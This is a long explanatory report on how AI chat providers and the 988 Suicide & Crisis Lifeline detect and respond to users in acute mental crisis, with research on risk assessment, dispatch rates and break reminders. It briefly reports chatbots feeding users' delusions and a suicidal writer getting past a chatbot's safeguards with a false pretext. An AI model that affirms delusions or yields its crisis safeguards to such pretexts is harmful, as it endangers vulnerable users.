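# How AI Companies Respond When a User Appears to Be in Acute Mental Crisis

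## What an acute crisis looks like in a chat, and what a provider can do

Some people who write to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are in acute mental crisis. They may describe a plan to kill themselves, or a conviction that strangers are putting thoughts into their head. The company that runs the assistant must decide how the software responds and whether any staff get involved. Its options range from suggesting a break to calling the emergency services.

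An acute crisis is a state in which a person may soon come to serious harm from suicidal intent, self-injury, psychosis or mania. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), a study of how language models handle crisis messages, distinguishes a crisis, which is immediate and may call for urgent help, from a diagnosis, which describes persistent symptoms. A person can be in crisis without a diagnosis, or have long-standing depression without being in immediate danger.

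### From passive ideation to intent

Clinicians commonly grade suicidal thinking with the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (C-SSRS), a short list of plain questions. Three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, and in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for clinical trials, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. The shortest versions have two to six questions, and the person asking needs no mental health training.

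The scale has five levels of suicidal thought. At the first, called passive ideation, a person wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up. Active ideation starts at the second level, with thoughts of killing oneself. At the third, the person has also considered how, but has no specific plan and no intention of acting. At the fourth, the person intends to act, and at the fifth, they also have a plan with at least some of the details worked out. A final question, about behaviour, is whether the person has ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life, and whether that was in the past three months.

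In the version for primary care, the last question that gets a "yes" determines what the clinic does. The first two levels lead to a referral to mental health services. The third leads to a consultation with a psychiatric nurse or social worker, and staff consider safety precautions. At the fourth level or above, or after any suicidal behaviour in the past three months, staff must take those precautions.

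An assistant that responds to every mention of suicide with the same phone number ignores this gradation. Assessing a person only once would also be a mistake. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that people can move towards crisis and back again within a single conversation.

### Self-injury, psychosis and mania

Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate self-harm without the wish to die, often to relieve emotional pain. It is more common than suicide, and people who do it have a higher risk of becoming suicidal. For self-injury, a therapist teaches other ways to get through the painful moment, whereas suicidal thoughts may call for a safety plan, which is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts. Self-injury and suicidal thoughts can be hard to tell apart from text alone.

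Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with fixed false beliefs or voices that nobody else hears. Mania is a period of extreme energy and elation or irritability, often with little sleep and reckless decisions. The Columbia scale does not cover either, and a person in either state may never mention harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an example chat in which the user reports that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and asks for help only with making the aircraft stop.

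An assistant that plays along can make such a state worse. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes two preprints on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The messages showed signs that both sides feed a delusion, which the user may start and the chatbot keeps going. Some of the logs came from people who came forward after such an episode, so the research can show how these delusions develop but not how common they are.

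Lists of mental health crises differ in what they include. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's list has six categories: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, trouble with drugs or alcohol, and dangerous risk-taking. It has no separate category for psychosis or mania, which OpenAI chose as its first priority outside suicide and self-harm. Two counts of "mental health crises" may therefore cover different groups of people.

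### Why clinicians cannot predict an attempt

The Columbia scale describes a person's present state, but clinicians are bad at predicting what the person will do. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews the evidence. One meta-analysis pooled 37 studies that sorted psychiatric patients into high and low risk. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, against 0.9% of the low-risk patients. The high-risk patients were therefore more likely to die by suicide, but about 95% of them did not, and 44% of the patients who did were outside the high-risk group. In another meta-analysis, 70% of the patients who injured themselves after leaving hospital had been rated not at risk by clinicians.

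Suicide is hard to predict mainly because it is rare. In a study of more than 80,000 people, those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide over four years as those who reported none, but 99.7% of them did not die by suicide in that time. Predictions are worse over shorter periods, and a chat provider usually needs to judge the risk that same night. Using a model rather than counted cases, Teismann and colleagues estimate that among people just out of psychiatric hospital, a one-year prediction would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct one, and a one-day prediction about 4,600.

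Suicide risk is hard to assess for other reasons too. Between 50% and 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them. Suicidal thoughts also change quickly in intensity, so an assessment soon goes out of date. And 11% to 17% of people who attempted suicide report having had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and found that the algorithms did no better than the older rating scales. Of the people the algorithms marked as high risk, only about 6% to 17% went on to self-harm or die by suicide.

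England's NICE guideline on self-harm warns clinicians not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. Teismann and colleagues suggest that clinicians instead assess what the person needs and how severe their current state is, and act on that. A chat provider can apply the same idea. Its software has to recognise when a user states an intent to die, and the gravity of the possible harm is reason enough to respond without predicting what the user will do. This is easier than predicting suicide, but still difficult, and the five models that Arnaiz-Rodriguez tested, several of them small or by now dated, all handled indirect and ambiguous signals poorly.

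### What the assistant does not know

Saltz and Leibowicz observe that past behaviour is the best guide to future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to it. The user's age is also uncertain, since underage users can often misstate it, and in many chats the user's location is uncertain too. The reply in OpenAI's example chat offers 988, the American crisis line, "if you're in the U.S.", although the ChatGPT interface can also show OpenAI's localised list of crisis resources.

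A provider also can't easily tell whether a user's story is true, because a novelist, a nurse and a person in danger may all ask about suicide in the same words. While suicidal, the writer Django Ellenhorn, whose essay Saltz and Leibowicz cite, got past a chatbot's safeguards by giving a false reason for asking.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something quite different if the user showed signs of distress earlier, sometimes in another chat. The company uses "safety summaries", short factual notes that make such signs available in later conversations for a limited time.

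A provider's chat logs may contain the only warning that a user is in crisis, because some people tell a chatbot what they have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a 2026 survey, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those users had told nobody they did so.

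### The parts of a product that can act

Four parts of a chat product can respond. The first is the model, which writes the replies. Its developers train it in advance on what to say and what to refuse. The model runs at every turn, but its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged.

The classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads a conversation and flags signs of crisis. It doesn't write to the user, but its flag triggers another response, such as Claude's crisis banner, which links to helplines. Classifiers also fail. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes lapses in blocking harmful content mostly to a classifier that underestimated how severe the content was.

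The interface is everything the app puts on the screen that the model did not write, such as banners, break reminders and parental controls. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, who tested five consumer models in early 2026, note that people who reach a model directly through its programming interface (API) may not get the safety controls of the company's own app. Meta leaves much of this to the developers who build on its models. It publishes a classifier, Llama Guard, and they choose whether to use it.

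The last of the four is the review team, the staff who read flagged conversations and decide what happens next. Only this team can apply human judgement to a single case, but it is easily overwhelmed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

In rough order of how far they reach into the user's life, a provider's main options are these:

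| Option | What happens | Demand on the user | Demand on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A message suggests a pause | A click to dismiss it | A timer and a well-judged message |
| Changed reply | The model calms the exchange, refuses dangerous details or declines to affirm a false belief | A more cautious assistant, with no say in the matter | Clinical advice, training and testing |
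| Referral | The model or a crisis banner points to a helpline or another person | The effort of making contact, at a bad moment | Reliable detection, and correct helplines for each country |
| Time limit | The service stops after a set time | Loss of the conversation, wanted or not | A rule, and a way to know whom it covers |
| Human review | Staff read a flagged conversation | Loss of privacy towards the company | Trained readers, available at all hours |
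| Alert to a contact or parent | The company warns someone the user knows | Loss of privacy towards that person | Contact details, a threshold for alerts and quick decisions |
| Active rescue | Emergency services go to the person, if need be without consent | Loss of control over what happens next | The person's location, and links to local emergency services |

Where the time limit belongs is debatable because it reveals nothing about the user but overrides their wishes and could cut them off mid-crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that ending a conversation then may itself cause harm.

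Another option is the warm handoff, which falls between referral and human review. The first helper connects the person directly to the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. As of February 2026, they knew of no AI company that connected users in crisis directly to human support or that passed self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI had cited users' privacy as its reason for not involving the police.

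### How many users are in crisis

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer calculated that the first group was about 1.2 million people a week and the second about 560,000. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania.

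OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the shares estimated in October 2025 still applied, that would mean roughly 1.35 million and 630,000 people, but there is no particular reason to think they did. Researchers were still citing the October 2025 estimates in August 2026.

The estimates cover what people write and don't measure what they do later. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the shares would count them more than once.

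The reliability of such a count depends on the classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true crises the classifier flags, specificity is the share of other conversations it leaves unflagged, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are true crises. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common crises are. When they are rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce more false positives (flags on people who are not in crisis) than true ones, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. OpenAI's post does not report any of the three measures for its own estimates.

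McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, report accuracy figures for a classifier that detects mental health talk in general rather than crises. They ran it on 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations and checked it on a random 370, which two people had labelled independently. In that check, it flagged 87% of the conversations about mental health (its sensitivity) and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Its positive predictive value was 67%, so a third of the conversations it flagged were not about mental health.

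The estimated share of mental health conversations depended mostly on the definition. When McBain and colleagues required a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. When they included even peripheral mentions of mental health, 4.90% did, 23 times as many. The higher figure may be too high, because a classifier with 95% specificity wrongly flags about 5% of conversations on other subjects. If that error rate held across the corpus, false positives could account for most of the 4.90%.

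The lower figure is close to OpenAI's 0.15% only by coincidence. It is the share of conversations about any psychological problem, while OpenAI's figure is the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. McBain and colleagues want future reports to count crises, clinical help-seeking and general emotional talk separately, since each needs a different safeguard.

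## How the 988 Lifeline handles people at risk

Crisis line counsellors work under many of the same limits as a chat provider. They usually have never met the person, cannot see them, and may have only minutes to judge how serious the situation is. But they have a written procedure for the whole conversation, and researchers have studied crisis lines for decades.

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the main American service, and people can call, text or reach it by web chat at any hour. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a network of more than 200 independent centres. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, oversees it, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it. The number 988 replaced a ten-digit one in July 2022.

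### From the first question to the follow-up

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets out the rules for handling people at risk, and every centre must have a written policy consistent with them. 988 Lifeline's supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, explains how to apply the rules.

Counsellors must ask everyone about suicide, whatever the person wants to talk about. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes of the start of a call, or within five to seven messages of a text or chat. Counsellors ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything today to harm themselves. They can choose their own words as long as they get the same information. The question about thoughts covers several days because some people will talk about earlier in the week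 before they are ready to talk about tonight. Counsellors ask about actions to find out whether it is safe to keep talking or whether an attempt has already begun.

If the person has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor assesses their safety under four headings: desire, intent, capability and buffers. Buffers are whatever protects the person, such as ties to other people or plans for the future. The Columbia scale mostly grades the suicidal thoughts themselves, whereas this assessment also covers the person's ability to act on them and what is keeping them from doing so.

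The counsellor then judges whether the risk is imminent, which the guide defines as the person being likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future" unless somebody acts. A counsellor may judge the risk imminent when someone states both a desire and an intent to die and is capable of carrying it out. Passive ideation alone would not qualify, nor would active ideation without intent.

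Counsellors spend much of the conversation trying to lower the person's distress. They listen, fill gaps in their understanding, and try to build enough trust for the person to help with their own safety. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), describes a study in which Mishara and colleagues listened in on 1,431 calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. Callers did better, and hung up less often, when the helper was supportive, showed empathy and respect, and worked with them on the problem.

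The counsellor and caller then make a safety plan together. The plan lists warning signs, coping steps and contacts, and ideally also distractions and ways to make the person's surroundings safer. It should fit what came up in the assessment, so a person whose risk rises when they are alone at night would get a different plan from someone going through a divorce.

When someone needs more than a conversation, the counsellor may arrange a warm handoff, for which the guide's nearest equivalent is a three-way call. If a worried friend has contacted the Lifeline, the counsellor can add the person at risk to the call and speak to them directly. The counsellor can also set up a three-way call with the person's therapist, if the friend has the therapist's details and the person at risk can't or won't tell the therapist themselves. Centres must also seek formal agreements with local mobile crisis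 teams, which send mental health workers to the person. After any emergency dispatch, the centre must confirm that responders reached the person, or record what it did if it couldn't confirm this. An assistant that displays a phone number does none of this, and users may not ring the number.

At the end of the conversation, the counsellor offers follow-up if the person needs it. The evidence on timing comes from a hotline in Beijing that calls high-risk callers back after a day, a week, and one, three, six and twelve months. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that, among callers who attempted suicide in the year after their call, 60% first did so within a month. Six of the seven callers who died by suicide died within a month. A follow-up call six weeks later would therefore come too late for many people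 at risk.

### Question, Persuade, Refer

Most people who hear about someone's suicidal thoughts do not have a counsellor's training. Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is a short course that trains them as "gatekeepers". They learn to ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and has a plan, to persuade the person to accept help, and to refer them to somebody who can provide it. Saltz and Leibowicz compare QPR to CPR, which a bystander gives until an ambulance comes.

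One of the people they consulted asked whether a chatbot might serve as a gatekeeper rather than as an emergency service. The idea is attractive partly because a gatekeeper does not have to treat anyone or predict who will die. A gatekeeper has to ask directly about suicide, which many people avoid for fear of making things worse, and then keep talking long enough to persuade the person to accept help. A language model can do both in principle.

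A chatbot on its own can refer someone to help only by giving advice and a link, while a human gatekeeper can also phone a relative, sit with the person, or drive them to a clinic. The 988 Lifeline's guide relies on friends and relatives for this kind of help, including keeping close watch on the person until a professional can see them.

There is also less evidence on gatekeepers than on crisis lines. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) excluded gatekeeper programmes because another team had reviewed them in 2025. That team's findings included changes in trainees' behaviour, such as how often they stepped in. This is encouraging, but stepping in more often does not necessarily prevent suicide attempts, and results for trained humans would not necessarily hold for software.

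### Sending help without consent

The 988 Lifeline's policy requires counsellors to first work with a person at imminent risk to increase their safety, and then to look for the least invasive step that would be enough, such as a friend coming over, a lift to hospital or a visit from a mobile crisis team. Counsellors may request active rescue without consent only as a last resort, when the person remains unwilling or unable to secure their own safety despite these efforts, or when an attempt has already begun. In those cases, the policy requires them to request it.

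A supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open, and ideally approves a dispatch before the counsellor requests it. A colleague of equal rank does not count as a supervisor. Supervisors then review every dispatch, including those the person agreed to, ideally within 72 hours. The review form covers whether the counsellor tried to calm the situation, sought consent, exhausted the other options and asked about any advance directive, a document in which a person sets out how they want to be treated in a future crisis. SAMHSA and Vibrant's current policy, last revised in June 2024, replaces rules from 2007 and 2011.

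Critics doubt that the new wording changes much. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, an activist and former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the December 2022 revision had dropped the term "active rescue" but was "not that different" in how it worked. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent. On that view, people still have to fear such interventions even if centres use them only as a last resort.

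The policy also depends on a judgement that nobody can make reliably. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a white paper for Vibrant, Drapeau (2024) acknowledges that two counsellors may assess the same situation differently, and that the definition of imminent risk does not specify how short a "very short time frame" is. Drapeau also cites the psychiatrist Robert Simon's earlier warning that the word "imminence" suggests a certainty that does not exist. To address this, Lifeline counsellors make the judgement in conversation with the person at risk, who can correct it, and a second person is available to question it. A classifier has neither of these checks unless the company adds them.

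### How often a call ends in dispatch

The Lifeline has long said that less than 2% of calls end in an emergency dispatch. Drapeau re-examined the data behind that figure. At centres that reported on imminent risk between 2019 and 2023, counsellors sent emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%. At the national backup centres, which take calls that local centres don't answer in time, the rate was 1.7%. Across all the data collections, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 3.0%.

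These rates include people who agreed to the dispatch. At the first group of centres, 16,402 dispatches were involuntary, or about 0.8% of all calls. In about another 0.3% of calls, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether that person had consented. Even if none of them had, involuntary dispatches would account for about 1.1% of calls.

An average like this hides large differences between centres. In a sample of calls from 2007, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of that gap, but its size suggests that a person's chance of a police visit depended partly on which centre answered.

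Counsellors send help much more often when they consider a caller to be at imminent risk. Gould and colleagues studied 491 such calls at eight centres in 2012. Counsellors sent help with the caller's cooperation in 19.1% of them and without it in 24.6%. In 192 of the calls, about 39%, they judged that the risk had fallen enough during the conversation that no rescue was needed.

When a friend or relative calls about someone at imminent risk, counsellors send help without that person's consent more often than with it. In data from April to September 2021, they sent help without consent in 28.3% of these calls and with consent in 16%. An AI company that phoned a crisis line about a user would also be a third-party caller, but it could offer less help than a friend because it often has no way to bring the user into the call.

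Drapeau describes weaknesses in all of these figures. Centres report their own data and define the categories differently, and many stopped reporting once the extra payments for it ended. The figures also cover only calls, while a chat provider would most want data on texts and chats.

### Answer rates and waiting times

A referral is only useful if somebody answers. GAO analysed the Lifeline's performance from July 2022 to September 2025:

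| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Share answered | About 83% in July 2022, about 90% in September 2025 | About 82% to 100%, depending on the month | About 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
| Average wait, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes | 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes |
| Wait before a backup centre takes over | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
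| Answered by a local centre, September 2025 | About 83% | About 43% | About 39% |

Some contacts go unanswered because people change their mind and hang up, which is not a failure of the service. But some states do worse than the national average. In September 2025, individual states answered between about 57% and 100% of their calls.

Text and chat are less dependable ways to reach the Lifeline than calling, but someone who has been typing to an assistant may well prefer to keep typing. Text and chat conversations last longer, so counsellors become free less often, and some states don't staff these channels around the clock. In June and July 2024, a surge in texts and chats lengthened waits and lowered answer rates, and text answer rates dipped again in the summer of 2025. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports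 a later GAO review that found stable answer rates for calls and texts over fiscal year 2025 as a whole, but again large swings in waiting times for texts and chats.

Where a contact is routed matters because local centres know the nearby clinics and crisis teams. The Lifeline routes calls by the caller's approximate location. It still routes texts by the phone number's area code, which may belong to a city the person left years ago, but it plans to start using location by April 2027. It routes chats by the zip code the person enters.

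Demand is still rising, with 15% more contacts in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). The Lifeline received about 673,000 contacts in September 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. Many of those users live outside the United States, but contacts to the Lifeline would rise noticeably if even a modest share of the Americans among them took up a referral. GAO interviewed officials from nine states and two territories, and five reported trouble recruiting and keeping staff.

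The services behind the number also change. In July 2025 the federal government closed the Lifeline's specialised option for LGBTQ+ youth, who had made up about a tenth of its contacts. The option was working again by October 2026, according to *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support* (Gebbia, 2026). A model whose training data ended between those dates could tell a young person that the option doesn't exist.

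### What happens to callers afterwards

Callers generally feel better at the end of a call than at the start, but it is much harder to show that the call caused the improvement or that the improvement lasts.

Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis lines from 1990 to May 2018 and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Most compared callers before and after a single call, or looked at them only once. Many left out the callers at highest risk. Only three studies covered chat, none covered text, and only two were randomised trials.

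Gould and colleagues ran the stronger of the two trials. Centres in the Lifeline's predecessor network received a two-day course, Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Observers who took no part in the calls rated 1,507 of them in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached an ASIST-trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call, and 1.35 times the odds of seeming more hopeful. This is good evidence that the training improves calls. But both groups of callers reached a counsellor, so the trial can't show how much better a call is than no call.

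Earlier monitoring had shown that helpers badly needed such training. In the 1,431 calls that Mishara and colleagues observed, helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. They fell below minimum standards in 15.6% of calls, and in four calls the helper encouraged the caller to go ahead with suicide. Drapeau adds that only six of 33 attempts in progress led to an emergency dispatch. That finding prompted the Lifeline's first guidelines on imminent risk. The procedure describes what counsellors ought to do, and the network developed it after finding that many did not do it, so a comparison between a chatbot and a human counsellor should specify whether the counsellor follows the procedure.

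More recent research is mostly favourable but has similar limits. Spahn and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible services for suicidal adults, including nine on telephone lines and seven on text-based help. The telephone and text services consistently reduced distress or suicidal thoughts, usually measured from the start to the end of the contact. The exception was a moderated online forum where suicidal people wrote to one another. Of the users surveyed, 35% felt better afterwards, 12% felt worse and 53% noticed no change. Spahn and colleagues did not formally rate the quality of the studies, so their agreement may partly reflect shared flaws.

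In two of the telephone studies, Gould and colleagues examined what happened after the call. In one, they interviewed 376 callers and found that 44% of those given a referral had later used mental health care. Attitudes, money and practical obstacles kept the others away. In the other, they interviewed 550 suicidal callers who had received follow-up calls, and 79% said that the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. That figure is not a success rate, because the interviews included only people who were still alive and willing to talk to the service, and few of them can know what they would have done without the follow-up.

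The Beijing study is unusual because Wu and colleagues tracked suicidal acts for a year. They started with 2,000 callers aged 12 to 25 who had a plan to act within 72 hours, had attempted suicide in the past two weeks, or were attempting it at the time. Of the 1,656 they could reach again, 271 attempted suicide and seven died by suicide, together 16.8%. The true share may be higher, because the callers they lost touch with had more often reported strong intent. Callers whose suicidal intent fell during the first call had a 44% lower risk of a later suicidal act than those whose intent did not.

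The study does not show that calming callers down protects them for months, because those who calm down easily may have been in less danger to begin with, and it has no comparison group of similar young people who never called. The before-and-after studies have no comparison group either. A crisis often eases within hours by itself, and people tend to call when they feel worst, so many would have improved in that half hour anyway. A randomised trial that denied suicidal people a helpline would show whether the calls help, but no ethics board would allow it.

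### Suicide deaths after 988 began

One way to assess the Lifeline is to study a whole population before and after a change in the service. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports on such a study, which Patel, Liu and Jena published in *JAMA* in April 2026. They used death records from 1999 onwards to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued. They projected 39,901 deaths. The actual number was 35,529, which is 11.0% lower (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

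Several checks suggest that the Lifeline contributed to the fall in suicide deaths. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls had grown most, and 10.6% below it in the ten where they had grown least. Among people aged 65 and over, who use the Lifeline less, the drop was only 4.5%. Cancer deaths, which a hotline should not affect, did not change significantly, and England, which had no comparable launch, saw no similar fall among young people.

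The comparison between states is less convincing than it looks. Calls grew six times as much in the first group as in the second (146% against 24%), but deaths fell less than twice as much. The second group's 10.6% drop in deaths, despite much smaller growth in calls, suggests that something else was also reducing deaths or that the projection was too high everywhere. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, says in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states that took up 988 most may also have been investing more in suicide prevention generally.

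*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, by Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, reports a less hopeful result. It compares states by how many calls their own centres failed to answer before 988. The states with the most unanswered calls had the most to gain from the new funding, and they did answer more calls afterwards, but the paper found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths.

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. A comparison between states can't detect a benefit that reached all of them equally, such as a memorable number. And before 988, backup centres elsewhere could take calls that a state's own centres had missed, so part of the improvement was that calls were answered in-state instead of elsewhere. Still, if answering more calls locally had saved many lives, Hansen and colleagues would have had a fair chance of detecting it. The national trend has also become less encouraging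 since the *JAMA* study's data ended. According to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), suicide deaths across all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while contacts with 988 kept growing.

Companies deciding whether to refer users to 988 have evidence that most people who reach a trained counsellor are less distressed by the end of the call. Nothing in these studies suggests that a call usually makes things worse. It is still unknown whether the Lifeline prevents deaths, and if so, how many.

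### Fear of police and hospital

Some people never call 988, or hold back when they do. In a 2023 Pew and Ipsos poll of 5,052 American adults, cited by Drapeau, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Involuntary dispatch is rare overall, at about 1%, but that rate includes the many callers who are not suicidal. Someone who tells a counsellor about a suicide plan faces a considerably higher chance of it, and so has reason to be careful about what they say.

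Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that some avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hospital stay. They also heard that active rescue is especially fraught for minorities at higher risk of police violence. A poll about worries can't show how many people stay silent because of these fears rather than out of shame or because they don't want anyone to stop them. Police visits and forced hospital stays can also do harm themselves.

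Some of these people may be turning to AI instead. Scientific American reports that when Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 about where they would seek mental health support, far more named generative AI than the Lifeline. If part of the appeal is that a chatbot does not call the police, users could stop making the disclosures that would prompt a company to act once it starts calling. The Lifeline at least explains publicly when its counsellors contact emergency services, so people can find out before they seek help.

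People also need to trust a service with what they write. Crisis Text Line, a separate American nonprofit that counsels people by text message, lost some of that trust in January 2022 after Politico reported that it had been sharing data from its conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had founded and partly owned. Loris used the data to develop software for customer service staff. Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the practice. Critics questioned whether such conversations can ever be fully anonymous, and whether a person in crisis can meaningfully consent by accepting terms of service. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

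People objected that messages written in desperation were also put to commercial use, even though no one had shown that any texter came to harm and the texters had formally agreed. An AI company that wants its staff to read crisis conversations will face the same objection if it also uses those conversations to improve its products, and a clause in the terms of service is unlikely to satisfy its users either.

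## Break reminders and time limits: ChatGPT and Character.AI

A clock can trigger break reminders and time limits without anyone reading the conversation. This protects the user's privacy and costs the company very little money, but it also means that the reminders and limits don't depend on what the user is writing about.

### ChatGPT's break reminders

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025 in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The reminders appear "during long sessions", but OpenAI did not say how long a session has to be or whether anything besides its length counts. It planned to keep adjusting when and how they appear. The post shows a small pop-up that tells the user they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The user can carry on with one click. The two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither is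 labelled as a way to end the session.

Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, would show all its users a break reminder after an hour with a chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

OpenAI presented the reminders as a way to keep users in control of their time. It wrote that it does not aim to hold people's attention and that less time spent in ChatGPT often means the product worked, although it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was developing separate tools to detect distress. It would be unfair to judge the reminders as a crisis measure because OpenAI did not offer them as one.

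The post doesn't say how many people take the suggested break. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI still lists suggestions to step away "after extended use" among its safeguards, but gives no results. OpenAI could measure how often people stop chatting after a reminder and compare that with similar users who did not get one. The findings would also be useful to other chatbot companies, because California now requires companion chatbots to show break reminders to minors.

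### What similar prompts achieve elsewhere

The closest evidence comes from online gambling. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up that an operator showed to people who had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the pop-up was introduced with 400,000 from afterwards. Nine times as many players stopped at 1,000 games with the pop-up, though almost nobody had stopped there before. In a follow-up by Auer and Griffiths (2015), only 0.67% of players stopped after a plain pop-up, and only 1.39% after one that also told them how few people play for so long. Neither study assigned players to the messages at random.

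Prompts seem to do more for people who want to cut down. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before a social media app opens and lets them back out. Over six weeks, the 280 participants backed out of 36% of their attempts to open one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who could set their own daily limits spent about 22 minutes a day, or roughly 16%, less on the apps studied than the others did.

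ChatGPT's reminder is more like the plain gambling pop-up. The user has not asked for it, it comes late in the session, and it is easy to dismiss. This suggests that it has a small effect, although people may find it easier to leave a chatbot than a slot machine.

### Overuse over weeks and a crisis tonight

A reminder that reduces use helps only if using the chatbot less is good for the person. In a randomised trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end, and they socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so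 the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people chatted more.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants and blocked their access to more than thirty of these tools. Participants were randomly assigned to stop for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, a small difference, and met more people in person. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

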